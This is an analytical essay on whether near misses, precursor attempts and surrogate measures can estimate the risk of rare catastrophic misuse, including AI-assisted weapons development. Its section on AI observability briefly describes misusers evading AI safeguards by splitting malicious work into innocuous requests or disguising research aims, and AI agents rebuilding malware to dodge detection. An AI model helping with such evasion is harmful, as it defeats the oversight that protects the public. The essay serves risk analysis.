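# Near Misses and Precursor Attempts as Proxies for Rare Catastrophic Misuse

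## What near misses and precursor attempts are

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard, an error or luck. A precursor attempt is a deliberate step towards an attack that stops short of it, such as a plan, a purchase or a failed production run. Both interest people who study catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass casualties or comparable, largely irreversible harm. The standard example in artificial intelligence is an attacker who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon.

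Analysts have almost no catastrophes of this kind to count. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which violent non-state actors used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 284 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved a biological agent. Since 2011 every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison that a living organism makes and that does not spread from person to person. The 284 attacks caused 546 known deaths in total, and nothing in the database resembles an engineered pandemic.

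Lesser events are much easier to find. The other 309 entries in the database stopped before an attack, and AI companies now see even earlier activity in what people ask their models. The question is whether such events can serve as proxies for a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Definitions

The terms "near miss" and "precursor" come from industrial safety. *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a US National Academy of Engineering report, followed a workshop with specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power. Its committee defined precursors as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This deliberately broad definition includes equipment failures, human errors and even earthquakes. The committee described near misses as fragments of an accident scenario that people can observe without the accident happening.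 An appendix to the report, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), uses a stricter definition, in which a near miss is "an almost complete progression of events", one event short of an accident, and therefore a particularly severe kind of precursor.

The crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington in December 1974 illustrates the difference between a precursor and a near miss. The crew misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly cleared the same mountain. The misunderstanding was a precursor, and the United flight was a near miss.

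Usage differs even between chapters of the Academy's volume. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) applies the word precursor to any event or situation that would have led to serious harm if behaviour or conditions had been slightly different, which is close to the appendix's definition of a near miss. According to *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004), people in aviation rely on a shared experience of what a near miss is, such as two aircraft almost colliding, while people in nuclear power and chemical manufacturing draw on engineering culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves precursor for events above a certain severity, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, dates its first numerical cut-off to the analysis of events from 1987. Writers on AI also differ. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose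 AI*, count actual harms and near misses as incidents, whereas Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would count any event that weakens a provider's written case that its system does not threaten national security.

The number of events counted depends on the definition. The National Academy of Engineering warned that an organisation with a high threshold may never hear of a dangerous event that nobody anticipated, while one with a low threshold may be overwhelmed by false alarms. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible for a technology that is new or lacks quantitative risk analyses. AI is plainly new, and mostly lacks such analyses.

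For deliberate harm, a precursor is an event or condition on a possible path to catastrophe, such as a flaw in an AI model's safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it. A precursor attempt also requires intent. A barrier is anything that blocks the path, such as a safety system, a model's refusal, an arrest, or the plotter's lack of skill.

A proxy is something measurable that an analyst uses in place of something that nobody can measure directly, and the choice of proxy can greatly affect the estimate. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) recalls estimating the risk that the heat-shield tiles on NASA's space shuttle would cause the loss of a vehicle and its crew. She used weakly bonded tiles as the precursor and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high, and a contractor redid the analysis using tiles actually lost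 in flight. The shuttle had lost one tile in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000, because lost tiles were so rare that two could change the estimate threefold. Paté-Cornell's own proxy also had a gap, because she had not, in general, looked at the carbon panels on the edges of the wings, where debris seems to have struck *Columbia* first in the 2003 accident.

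### A ladder of signals

The signals that might serve as proxies for catastrophic misuse can be roughly ranked, from a question at the bottom to a failed attack at the top.

| Signal | Who can observe it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A query about weapons or dangerous biology | The AI or search company, if it looks | Why the person asked, since much of the knowledge is dual-use (useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes) |
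| A stated plan | Accomplices, informers, online platforms, sometimes an AI company | Whether the person means it, and could do it |
| An attempt to buy materials | Suppliers, banks, customs officers | The purpose, since legitimate buyers order many of the same things |
| Partial acquisition | The plotters, an owner who notices a theft, police after a search | How hard the missing parts would be to get |
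| Failed production | The plotters, and often nobody else before an arrest | Why it failed, and whether a second try would work |
| An attack that fails or is foiled | Intended victims, police, intelligence services, sometimes the press | How many people it would have killed, and whether the same barrier would hold again |

The middle of the ladder, where a plotter finds out whether he can make anything, is the hardest part to observe because production happens in private. Researchers who rely on public sources, as the Maryland team does, learn of it mainly when a case reaches a court or a newspaper.

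AI companies can now sometimes observe precursor attempts as they happen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of actors who were using Claude, the company's AI model, to develop software for conventional weapons. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece such work together from recovered hardware and public sources. The AI provider may still see only fragments. One Iranian actor in the same report split his hacking projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless, so a count of suspicious queries would have missed most of the work. Claude refused nine in ten of his openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards did less well against the smaller ones.

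Some people also skip steps on the way to an attack. Binder found that sophisticated pursuit or use of biological agents is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal cases involving insiders, who may already have access to what an outsider would have to order. In a chemical case in Hawaii, a criminal group released a fumigant in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. The group's businesses included a fumigation company, and the group burgled competing firms for more fumigant. Monitoring for suspicious customers and orders would probably have caught none of this.

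The hope that minor events can predict severe ones comes from the accident pyramid, the idea that fatal accidents, minor accidents and near misses occur in stable ratios. It goes back to figures that the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. If the ratios were stable, a safety manager could calculate the expected number of deaths from the number of near misses. The National Academy of Engineering makes a weaker claim. Citing the safety writers Bird and Germain, it says that near misses often outnumber accidents, and it points out that near misses preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant. These cases were picked in hindsight. They show that near misses can precede disasters, but calculating a ratio would also require counting all the near misses that led to nothing.

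### Three uses of a signal

Suppose an AI company bans an account for seeking help with a pathogen. An analyst might use that ban to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, track whether it is rising or falling, or find a weakness and fix it. People discussing AI misuse easily shift between these uses, although the evidence must meet quite different requirements for each.

Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires the most information. The analyst needs a count of precursors, the amount of activity in which they could have occurred (the exposure), and the chance that a given precursor would have led to catastrophe (the conditional probability). A list of bans provides only the count.

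An analyst can track changes in risk without knowing the conditional probability, as long as both that probability and the share of events that come to light stay constant. Neither assumption is safe. A company that hires more investigators will probably ban more accounts, whether or not the risk has changed. In the Maryland database, the yearly number of attacks does not closely follow the yearly number of plots that stopped short, so a fall in one would not have reliably indicated a fall in the other.

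Repair can start from a single event. After a United crew's narrow escape in 1974, the airline warned all its pilots about the hazard, which did not require calculating a ratio. The warning never reached TWA because there was no channel for sharing it. Sometimes the same data can support both repair and estimation. Paté-Cornell describes a study of an airline's maintenance records in which her students found that rare errors let the flaps and slats on the leading edge of the wing drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical time. The researchers calculated how likely it was to happen at take-off, at landing or in bad weather, which gave them the probability of an accident that had not yet occurred. The airline changed its maintenance procedure.

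More often, a signal is useful for one purpose but not another. American nuclear plants must by law report deviations from their licensing terms and failures of safety functions, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. The regulator has learned a great deal about particular weaknesses from those reports. Yet as of 2004, Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the precursor programme's results, because the selection criteria and risk models had changed so much. Similarly, Anthropic used its investigations to strengthen its safeguards, but it says the cases it published are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so their number doesn't show how common misuse is.

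A precursor without an accident is also hard to interpret, because it is evidence of danger, since something went wrong, and of safety, since no accident followed. Foam insulation from the space shuttle's external tank struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had photographs. The foam was a fault to repair from the first strike, but the many safe landings were also real data for estimating the risk, and people at NASA relied on them until they came to regard the strikes as an acceptable risk. The National Academy of Engineering suggests that the most important benefit of a precursor programme may be that it prevents this kind of complacency. That benefit is worth having even when the data do not support a risk estimate.

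### Accidents and attacks

Almost all of this thinking developed around accidents. The people who run precursor programmes usually handle criminal or malicious acts separately, to avoid protecting the culprits, so the precedents come from settings without an adversary.

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and confused the control room before part of the core melted. A valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio a year and a half earlier, causing similar confusion but no accident. Had the operators at Three Mile Island known about it, they could have prepared for the same failure, because publishing an incident report does not change how a valve fails. An attacker may read the report and change tactics, and may also choose when to act and hide the preparations. Human improvisation can play a part in accidents too, but usually without any intent to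 cause them. For example, at least one shuttle technician spat into the tile glue to make it cure faster, not to weaken the bond.

Attackers first choose a method, and they may switch to another if the plan fails or is blocked. In 2017 a cell in Sydney directed by the Islamic State planned a chemical attack, dropped it in favour of a bomb on an aircraft, failed at that, and returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. Of the 32 plots in the Maryland database that the plotters are known to have abandoned, Binder confirmed that 12 led to a later conventional plot. The movement of a blocked actor to another tool, supplier or method is called displacement. Because of it, a drop in one kind of signal may reflect fewer attackers or the same attackers doing something else.

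Concealment makes counts of attempts less reliable. Paté-Cornell compares the search for terrorist signals to looking for a needle that a deceptive opponent has hidden in a haystack. McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes users who disguised the purpose of their research to get past the safeguards. Concealment creates a selection effect, meaning that the attempts that come to light differ systematically from those that don't. Careless plotters are likely to be over-represented among known attempts, and they are probably not the ones who would have succeeded. Defenders also keep attempts secret, since an intelligence service that stops a plot early may never tell anyone.

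Attackers also respond to repairs. Anthropic describes a hacking group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Software is an extreme case, since a biological programme cannot rebuild its product as quickly and a barrier there may hold for much longer. Still, engineers who fix a weakness in a reactor do not face an opponent trying to get around the repair.

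Haimes (2004), in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, argues for a single framework for accidents, natural hazards and attacks because they can do the same damage to a system even though their initiating events differ. To make the framework fit, he defines "threat" as a potential intent to do harm in terrorism and as an initiating event in accidents. His argument is convincing about vulnerability, since a water utility with no backup is at risk whatever knocks it out, and its owner can fix that without knowing who might attack it. The argument is much weaker on how often the initiating event will occur, because intent has no failure rate that an engineer could estimate from past operation. Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema dealt with this by building one model of the terrorists' choices and one of the US government's, with feedback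 between them. Their inputs included beliefs about what the terrorists knew and wanted, and the published version contains only illustrative numbers because much of the relevant information is classified.

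## When a count of frequent events can measure a rare one

An analyst who knew how many precursors of each type there were, and how often each type leads to catastrophe, could calculate the risk with simple arithmetic. For each type, the analyst multiplies the number of precursors by the conditional probability of catastrophe, and then adds up the results:

*expected catastrophes = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …*

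Here *n₁* is the number of precursors of the first type, and *p₁* is the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. The formula holds even if the chains of events depend on each other. Two plotters who follow the same untested instructions will probably both fail or both succeed, which makes a double catastrophe more likely but doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes. The probability of at least one catastrophe is never higher than this expected number. The two are almost equal if the chains are independent and the expected number is small.

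Suppose that by the end of some year, 10,000 people have made a weapons-related query and gone no further, 50 have got as far as trying to buy materials, and 2 have attempted production. The probabilities below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Furthest stage reached | Number | Chance of catastrophe for each | Expected catastrophes | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
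| Query | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | 0.4% |
| Purchase attempt | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 19.9% |
| Production attempt | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 79.7% |
| Total | 10,052 | | 0.00251 | 100% |

The total is about 0.0025, or roughly one catastrophe in 400 such years. Queries account for more than 99 percent of the events but only 0.4 percent of the risk. Doubling the number of queries would almost double the total count but raise the risk by only 0.4 percent. One more production attempt would raise the risk by 40 percent but move the total count only from 10,052 to 10,053. If a government published the yearly number of suspicious events, that figure would therefore mostly reflect the number of queries.

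Each chain of events enters the sum once, at the furthest stage it has reached. Otherwise a plotter who asked questions, bought materials and attempted production would appear in three rows. The chance of catastrophe after a purchase attempt already includes the chance that the buyer goes on to production, so counting the same person in both rows would count part of the danger twice.

This works for chains still in progress, but precursor programmes usually look back at finished events and estimate how likely each one was to have gone further. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) showed that adding up these probabilities for past events at nuclear plants overestimates the rate of severe accidents.

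For example, suppose 1,000 attempts face two barriers in sequence, and each barrier stops nine in ten of those that reach it. On average, 900 attempts stop at the first barrier, 90 stop at the second, and 10 end in catastrophe. An analyst gives each of the 900 a 1 in 100 chance of having passed both barriers, which adds up to 9 catastrophes. Each of the 90 had a 1 in 10 chance of passing the second barrier, which adds another 9. The failures alone give an estimate of 18, when the true figure is 10. Both groups are evidence about the same danger, so the analyst should use one or the other. Multiplying all 1,000 attempts by 1 in 100 gives the right answer, and so does multiplying the 100 that passed the first barrier by 1 in 10.

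### Attackers who give no signal

So far every attacker has appeared somewhere in the table. Now suppose the authorities can see 1,000 amateurs, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, but cannot detect 3 skilled teams, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The amateurs contribute 0.0001 expected catastrophes and the teams contribute 0.003, for a total of 0.0031.

If a prevention campaign halves the number of amateurs, the visible count falls from 1,000 to 500, but the risk falls only from 0.0031 to 0.00305, a drop of less than 2 percent. If a fourth skilled team forms, the risk rises by about a third and the count doesn't change. The insider cases that Binder found suggest that this problem is real.

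The number of amateurs could still be informative if whatever drives it also drives the number of skilled teams. Suppose a new extremist movement doubles both. The count doubles and so does the risk, even though the amateurs contribute only about 3 percent of it. The count stops tracking the risk when the authorities act on the amateurs alone, as in the prevention campaign. An outside observer may be unable to tell a campaign that scares off careless people from a movement that is dying out.

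### Conditions for a valid proxy

A little algebra makes the requirements clearer. Let *A* be the number of attempts of a kind that can come to light, *d* the share of them that somebody detects, and *p* the chance that an attempt leads to catastrophe. Let *H* be the risk from people who give no signal. The observed count *C* is then *d* × *A*, on average, and the total risk *R* is *p* × *A* + *H*. Putting these together gives:

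*R = (p / d) × C + H*

The risk therefore rises and falls with the count if the conditional probability *p* and detection *d* stay constant and *H* stays proportional to *C*. This last condition requires visible and hidden attempts to have shared causes. Comparing years, countries or companies also requires knowing the exposure.

The conditional probability that a precursor leads to a catastrophe can change a great deal while the number of precursors does not fall. American nuclear regulators identified 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and 58 for 1980 and 1981 alone. Yet the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 in 1,000 to 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor year. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems, added protective features and less tendency for failures to occur together.

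With AI, the worry is a change in the opposite direction. A model that gave a novice useful help with production would raise *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts might not change, at least at first, and an analyst who watched only the count would then miss the increase in danger.

Detection is unlikely to stay steady either, because people are working to improve it. Suppose plotters make 200 attempts a year to buy materials and suppliers notice a quarter of them, for a count of 50. If better screening software lets suppliers notice half, the count doubles to 100 with no change in the number of attempts. If attempts also fell by 40 percent that year, to 120, the count would still rise to 60. The risk might have fallen by more than 40 percent, since a supplier who notices an attempt can refuse the sale.

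The effect on *p*, the average chance of catastrophe per case, depends on how detection improves. Suppliers may catch more cases just by lowering their threshold for suspicion. Most of the additional cases will be milder, so *p* will drop. An analyst who multiplies the new count by the old *p* will overestimate the risk.

Paté-Cornell gives a medical example in which researchers did have estimates of both detection and exposure. Anaesthetists in an Australian programme submitted anonymous reports of problems during operations. The initial data contained 29 reports of a breathing tube in the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and 27 of a severe allergic reaction. The researchers estimated that anaesthetists reported 10 percent of the misplaced tubes and 20 percent of the allergic reactions. They then calculated rates of 2.6 misplaced tubes and 1.2 allergic reactions per 10,000 operations (their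 figures imply about 1.1 million operations). If anaesthetists had really reported 20 percent of the misplaced tubes, the two rates would have been nearly the same.

Nobody has comparable reporting rates for attempts to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. The right measure of exposure is also less obvious than in an operating theatre. For misuse of AI, it might be the number of users, conversations, or people with some laboratory training. If an AI company's user numbers double in a year and it bans twice as many accounts, the rate of bans per user has not changed. That would be reassuring about its users' intentions, but twice as many dangerous users still means twice the expected number of catastrophes if nothing else has changed.

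### Uncertainty about the conditional probability

Suppose an analyst has counted the 50 purchase attempts perfectly, but knows only that each one has between a 1 in 1 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then between 0.00005 and 0.005, so the risk estimate spans the same factor of 100 as the probability estimate.

Counting more attempts barely improves the estimate of the risk. If attempts occur at random, a count of 50 leaves an uncertainty of about 14 percent in the underlying rate, while a count of 5,000 would leave about 1.4 percent. Both are tiny next to an uncertainty of a factor of 100. If that factor is a 90 percent range, the uncertainty from a count of 50 widens the range for the risk only to a factor of about 102, and even a perfect count would only bring it back to 100.

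The uncertainty also affects which signals look important. In the first example, queries contributed almost nothing because the assumed chance of catastrophe from each was 1 in 1 billion. If that chance were 1 in 1 million, the 10,000 queries would contribute 0.01 expected catastrophes, four times as much as all the purchase and production attempts combined. An analyst who dismisses queries as noise is assuming that this probability is very low, and should have evidence for that.

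Failed attempts provide little evidence about how low the chance of catastrophe is. If 50 purchase attempts all fail, a standard calculation puts the chance of catastrophe per attempt below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures in a row, all from attempts similar enough to pool.

Analysts usually get round this by breaking the path to catastrophe into stages and estimating the chance of passing each one. In support of this approach, the National Academy of Engineering quotes the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that breaking a problem up typically improves judgement when uncertainty is high, partly because an error in one part may offset an error in another. This is a good argument when the errors are unrelated. But if an analyst pessimistically doubles the chance of passing each of five stages,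 the final estimate is 32 times too high.

Failures at different stages may also be correlated. Suppose each of two barriers fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the second barrier fails half the time once the first has failed, both fail 1 time in 200, which is fifty times as often. Attackers who pass the first barrier are likely to be better than average at passing the next, because the same advantage can help with both. For example, a plotter with a genuine laboratory job may find it easier to get past a supplier's checks and may also know how to handle what arrives.

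### How precursor estimators perform

The risk analysts Vicki Bier and W. Yi studied this dependence in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (1995). Earlier Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief about a probability as data come in, had assumed that failures at successive stages of an accident are independent, which Bier and Yi considered unreasonable. A backup system may have one probability of failing in a routine test and another during an accident, after other systems have failed, but the two are related because the system has the same components in both situations. Bier and Yi's method estimates the two probabilities together, so a test result also shifts the estimate for accident conditions, though not necessarily by as much.

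Precursors are particularly useful here because they include cases in which several things went wrong at once. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors involving both will turn up more often than predicted by a model that assumes independence. An engineer can use the difference to correct the model. For deliberate attacks, the equivalent evidence would be cases in which a plotter got past several barriers before failing. Such cases are rare, but an analyst may learn more from one of them than from thousands of queries.

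A Bayesian analyst also needs a starting belief about how strongly the stages are related. In *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998), Yi and Bier built these starting beliefs with copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into one. An expert can describe each barrier separately and then specify how closely their failures go together. Yi and Bier tested the method only on hypothetical precursor data, so they showed that the calculation is practical but not that its estimates match real accident rates. Real data on catastrophic misuse are so scarce that the answer will depend heavily on the expert's starting assumptions.

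Statisticians have proposed several formulas for estimating an accident rate from precursor data, and it is difficult to find out which is best. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several of them by simulation, in which the researcher chooses the true accident rate and can see how far each estimate misses it. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, applied four estimators, including one of Bier's, to American reactor data from 1990 to 1993. Because the true rate for real plants was unknown, the researchers could compare the estimators only with one another and had to rely on theory for anything they said about bias.

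A simulation tests an estimator only in a world where the researcher's assumptions about barriers and dependence are true. An estimator that does well in the simulation may still do badly if a whole class of attackers never appears in the data, as in the example of the three skilled teams.

Precursor methods are easier to check in other fields where the outcome happens more often. Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) applied one to oil spills in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*. *Use of crash surrogates and exceedance statistics to estimate road safety* describes a way to estimate the chance that a precursor event on the road would have ended in a collision. It uses a Pareto distribution, which is related to the power laws that researchers fit to the sizes of terrorist attacks. Oil spills and collisions are rare for any one ship or driver, but there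 have been many of them, so analysts can compare predictions with results.

Even where outcomes do occur, researchers often assume that a proxy predicts them. In *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a reader's worry that there is little evidence for this in studies of programmes to prevent child maltreatment, premature birth and sudden infant death. Many of these studies measure proxies because the outcomes are so rare. Gelman replied that it makes sense to model precursor data, and suggested a hierarchical model, which estimates many related quantities together so that the data on each improve the estimates of the others. For infant deaths, the data would include some actual deaths, but for an engineered pandemic they would include none.

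### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians have worked out the most exact account of when one measurement can replace another. A clinical trial that waits for patients to die or fall seriously ill can take many years and thousands of participants, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this substitute a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that patients care about the true endpoint.

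Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued that a correlation between the two is not enough. On Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. The main criterion for this is that, once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the risk:

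*risk of the true endpoint, given surrogate and treatment = risk of the true endpoint, given surrogate alone*

The surrogate must also carry some information about the true endpoint, since otherwise a measurement unrelated to the disease could satisfy the equation. The equation fails if a treatment affects survival other than through the surrogate. For instance, if a cancer drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, two patients with equally small tumours would face different risks if only one had taken the drug.

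A measurement can therefore be a good surrogate for one treatment and a bad one for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be suitable for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, even though both kinds of drug are meant to prevent heart disease. Similarly, the number of suspicious purchase attempts might be a reasonable measure for comparing two ways of deterring suspicious buyers. It would be a poor measure of a safeguard on an AI model, because the safeguard might change what buyers can do with the materials without changing the number of purchases.

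Prentice also discusses whether the number of advanced breast cancers could replace the number of deaths in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside the category have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict, and an analyst defining a "serious" precursor attempt would have the same difficulty. A narrow definition leaves out dangerous people, but with a broad one, a new safeguard may deter the hobbyists in the category and not the professionals, so that the average case becomes more dangerous as the count falls.

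The best-known failure of a surrogate came from cardiology. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three such drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

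The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded. Only these responders entered the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. The test was unusually clean because the researchers already knew that the drugs could improve the surrogate in these patients.

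In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. The trial continued for a while with moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the protocol to seek patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems.

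Non-fatal events, the trial's equivalent of near misses, were about equally common in the two groups, even though patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of the others. These events included fainting and episodes of dangerously fast heart rhythm that the patient survived. Anyone who had monitored only them would have concluded that the drugs made no difference.

In CAST, the extra beats did identify patients at risk, but they did not reliably predict how these drugs would affect that risk. The trial shows that removing a real sign of danger may leave the danger unchanged or make it worse. It does not show that surrogates generally mislead.

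Prentice's criterion suggests how the same thing could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a company makes its model refuse more questions about pathogens, and the number of such questions falls. If the people who stopped asking have given up, the risk has probably fallen too. If they have moved to another company's model or to one they can run on their own computers, the risk has not fallen. It may even have risen, if the first company used to report worrying users to the police and the new provider does not. The count could also miss a safeguard that works, if people keep asking just as often but get nothing useful.

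A reversal like the one in CAST seems less likely here than a fall in the count with little effect on the risk, because a refusal has no obvious equivalent of a drug's toxicity. Still, Berger (2004) argues in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that when an improvement in a medical surrogate does not itself benefit anyone, researchers have to consider how far it implies an improvement in the real outcome. The same applies to misuse, because fewer questions about pathogens do not in themselves benefit the public.

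Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measurements would meet the standard. One reason was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which patients in the intervention group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for endpoints with two possible values. The first objection is serious, but the second matters little here because a catastrophe either happens or does not.

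Statisticians have since developed a less demanding approach. They check across many trials whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true endpoint. This can work for a useful but imperfect surrogate, though it still requires trials that measured the true endpoint. The CAST researchers discovered their mistake within two years because 89 of their 1,498 patients died. At the rate in the first example, someone checking a proxy for catastrophic misuse would wait about 400 years for a single case.

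## Whether minor accidents predict disasters

Researchers can test a proxy much faster in workplaces, because thousands of people die at work every year and employers record far more minor injuries. For most of a century, many safety managers have believed they could prevent deaths by studying and reducing minor injuries.

The belief that minor accidents predict disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers still draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid.

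The injuries at the top of Heinrich's pyramid were much less serious than people now tend to assume. The safety engineer Fred Manuele points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich counted an injury as major if the employer reported it to an insurer or the state, and wrote that most such injuries were not deaths, fractures or lost limbs. Later versions put a death at the top. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reproduces one from ConocoPhillips with 1 death, 30 injuries that cost working days, 300 recordable injuries (those that American employers must log), and estimates of 3,000 near misses and 300,000 risky behaviours.

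Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original files are lost. Manuele shows that the 75,000 accident reports often cited as its source (12,000 from insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners) were used for a separate estimate of what causes accidents. Heinrich gave no number of cases for the ratio until 1959, when the fourth edition of his book mentioned more than 5,000. Manuele doubts that this database existed, because more than 4,500 of the cases would have been accidents without injury, and companies rarely kept files on those. Even if the cases were real, 5,000 accidents in those proportions would include only about 15 major injuries. With so few, the true number of harmless accidents per major injury could easily be from about 180 to 540.

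Frank Bird, another American safety specialist, published a much larger study in 1969, based on about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each major injury, Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 accidents that caused no injury or damage. Writers disagree about what these categories contain. A more recent review, *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide...*, labels the 30 as near misses and the 600 as unsafe acts.

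Other ratios vary far more. In British examples that Rebbitt collects, food manufacturing had 48 accidents without injury for each reportable injury, while construction had 3,569. In confined spaces, where a worker may suffocate before anyone can help, figures from 1991 show only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. A safety manager who applied Heinrich's ratio there would badly underestimate the danger.

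### Description and prediction

The pyramid combines several claims that need separate evidence. *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) distinguishes the descriptive claim that severe injuries are rarer than minor ones from the predictive claim that reducing minor injuries reduces severe ones in proportion. If the predictive claim were true, a company that cut its minor injuries by 20 percent could expect 20 percent fewer deaths. Heinrich expected something like this because he believed that minor and major accidents have the same causes, which is known as the common-cause hypothesis.

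Jörgensen (2015) finds a pyramid of this kind, with more minor accidents than serious ones, in the accident statistics of most countries and of the European Union. But this pattern is little help with prediction, because minor and serious accidents can have different causes. Paper cuts are more common than fatal falls, for example, but getting rid of paper in an office does not make its stairs safer.

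American injury statistics contradict the predictive claim, at least in its exact form. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article on research at seven multinational companies, reports that over a 15-year period the national rate of nonfatal recordable injuries fell by 51 percent and the death rate by 25.5 percent. Manuele cites a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims below $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000.

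Deaths did still fall, so although the figures rule out a fixed ratio, they are compatible with the weaker claim that minor injuries and deaths tend to move in the same direction. Part of the gap may also come from incomplete records, since an employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the log much more easily than a death. Rebbitt mentions an argument by the researchers Lessin and McQuiston that poor injury reporting explains why the two rates have separated.

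Some comparisons also exaggerate the gap. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* contrasts an eight-year high of 5,190 deaths with a fall in the recordable incident rate from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016. This compares a raw count with a rate, and the count can rise just because more people are working.

In other cases, the two measures have been inversely related. John Mendeloff and Rachel Burns found in 2013 that American states with low rates of nonfatal construction injuries had high death rates, and vice versa. Underreporting could again be the reason, if employers in the more dangerous states also hide more injuries. Even then, anyone who used recorded injuries to rank the states by risk of death would get the order wrong.

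Airlines are a useful comparison because fatal crashes are so rare that passengers and regulators want a substitute measure of safety. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, measured the risk of death directly. They estimated that a passenger who took one random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years, or roughly 7 million flights, before dying in a crash.

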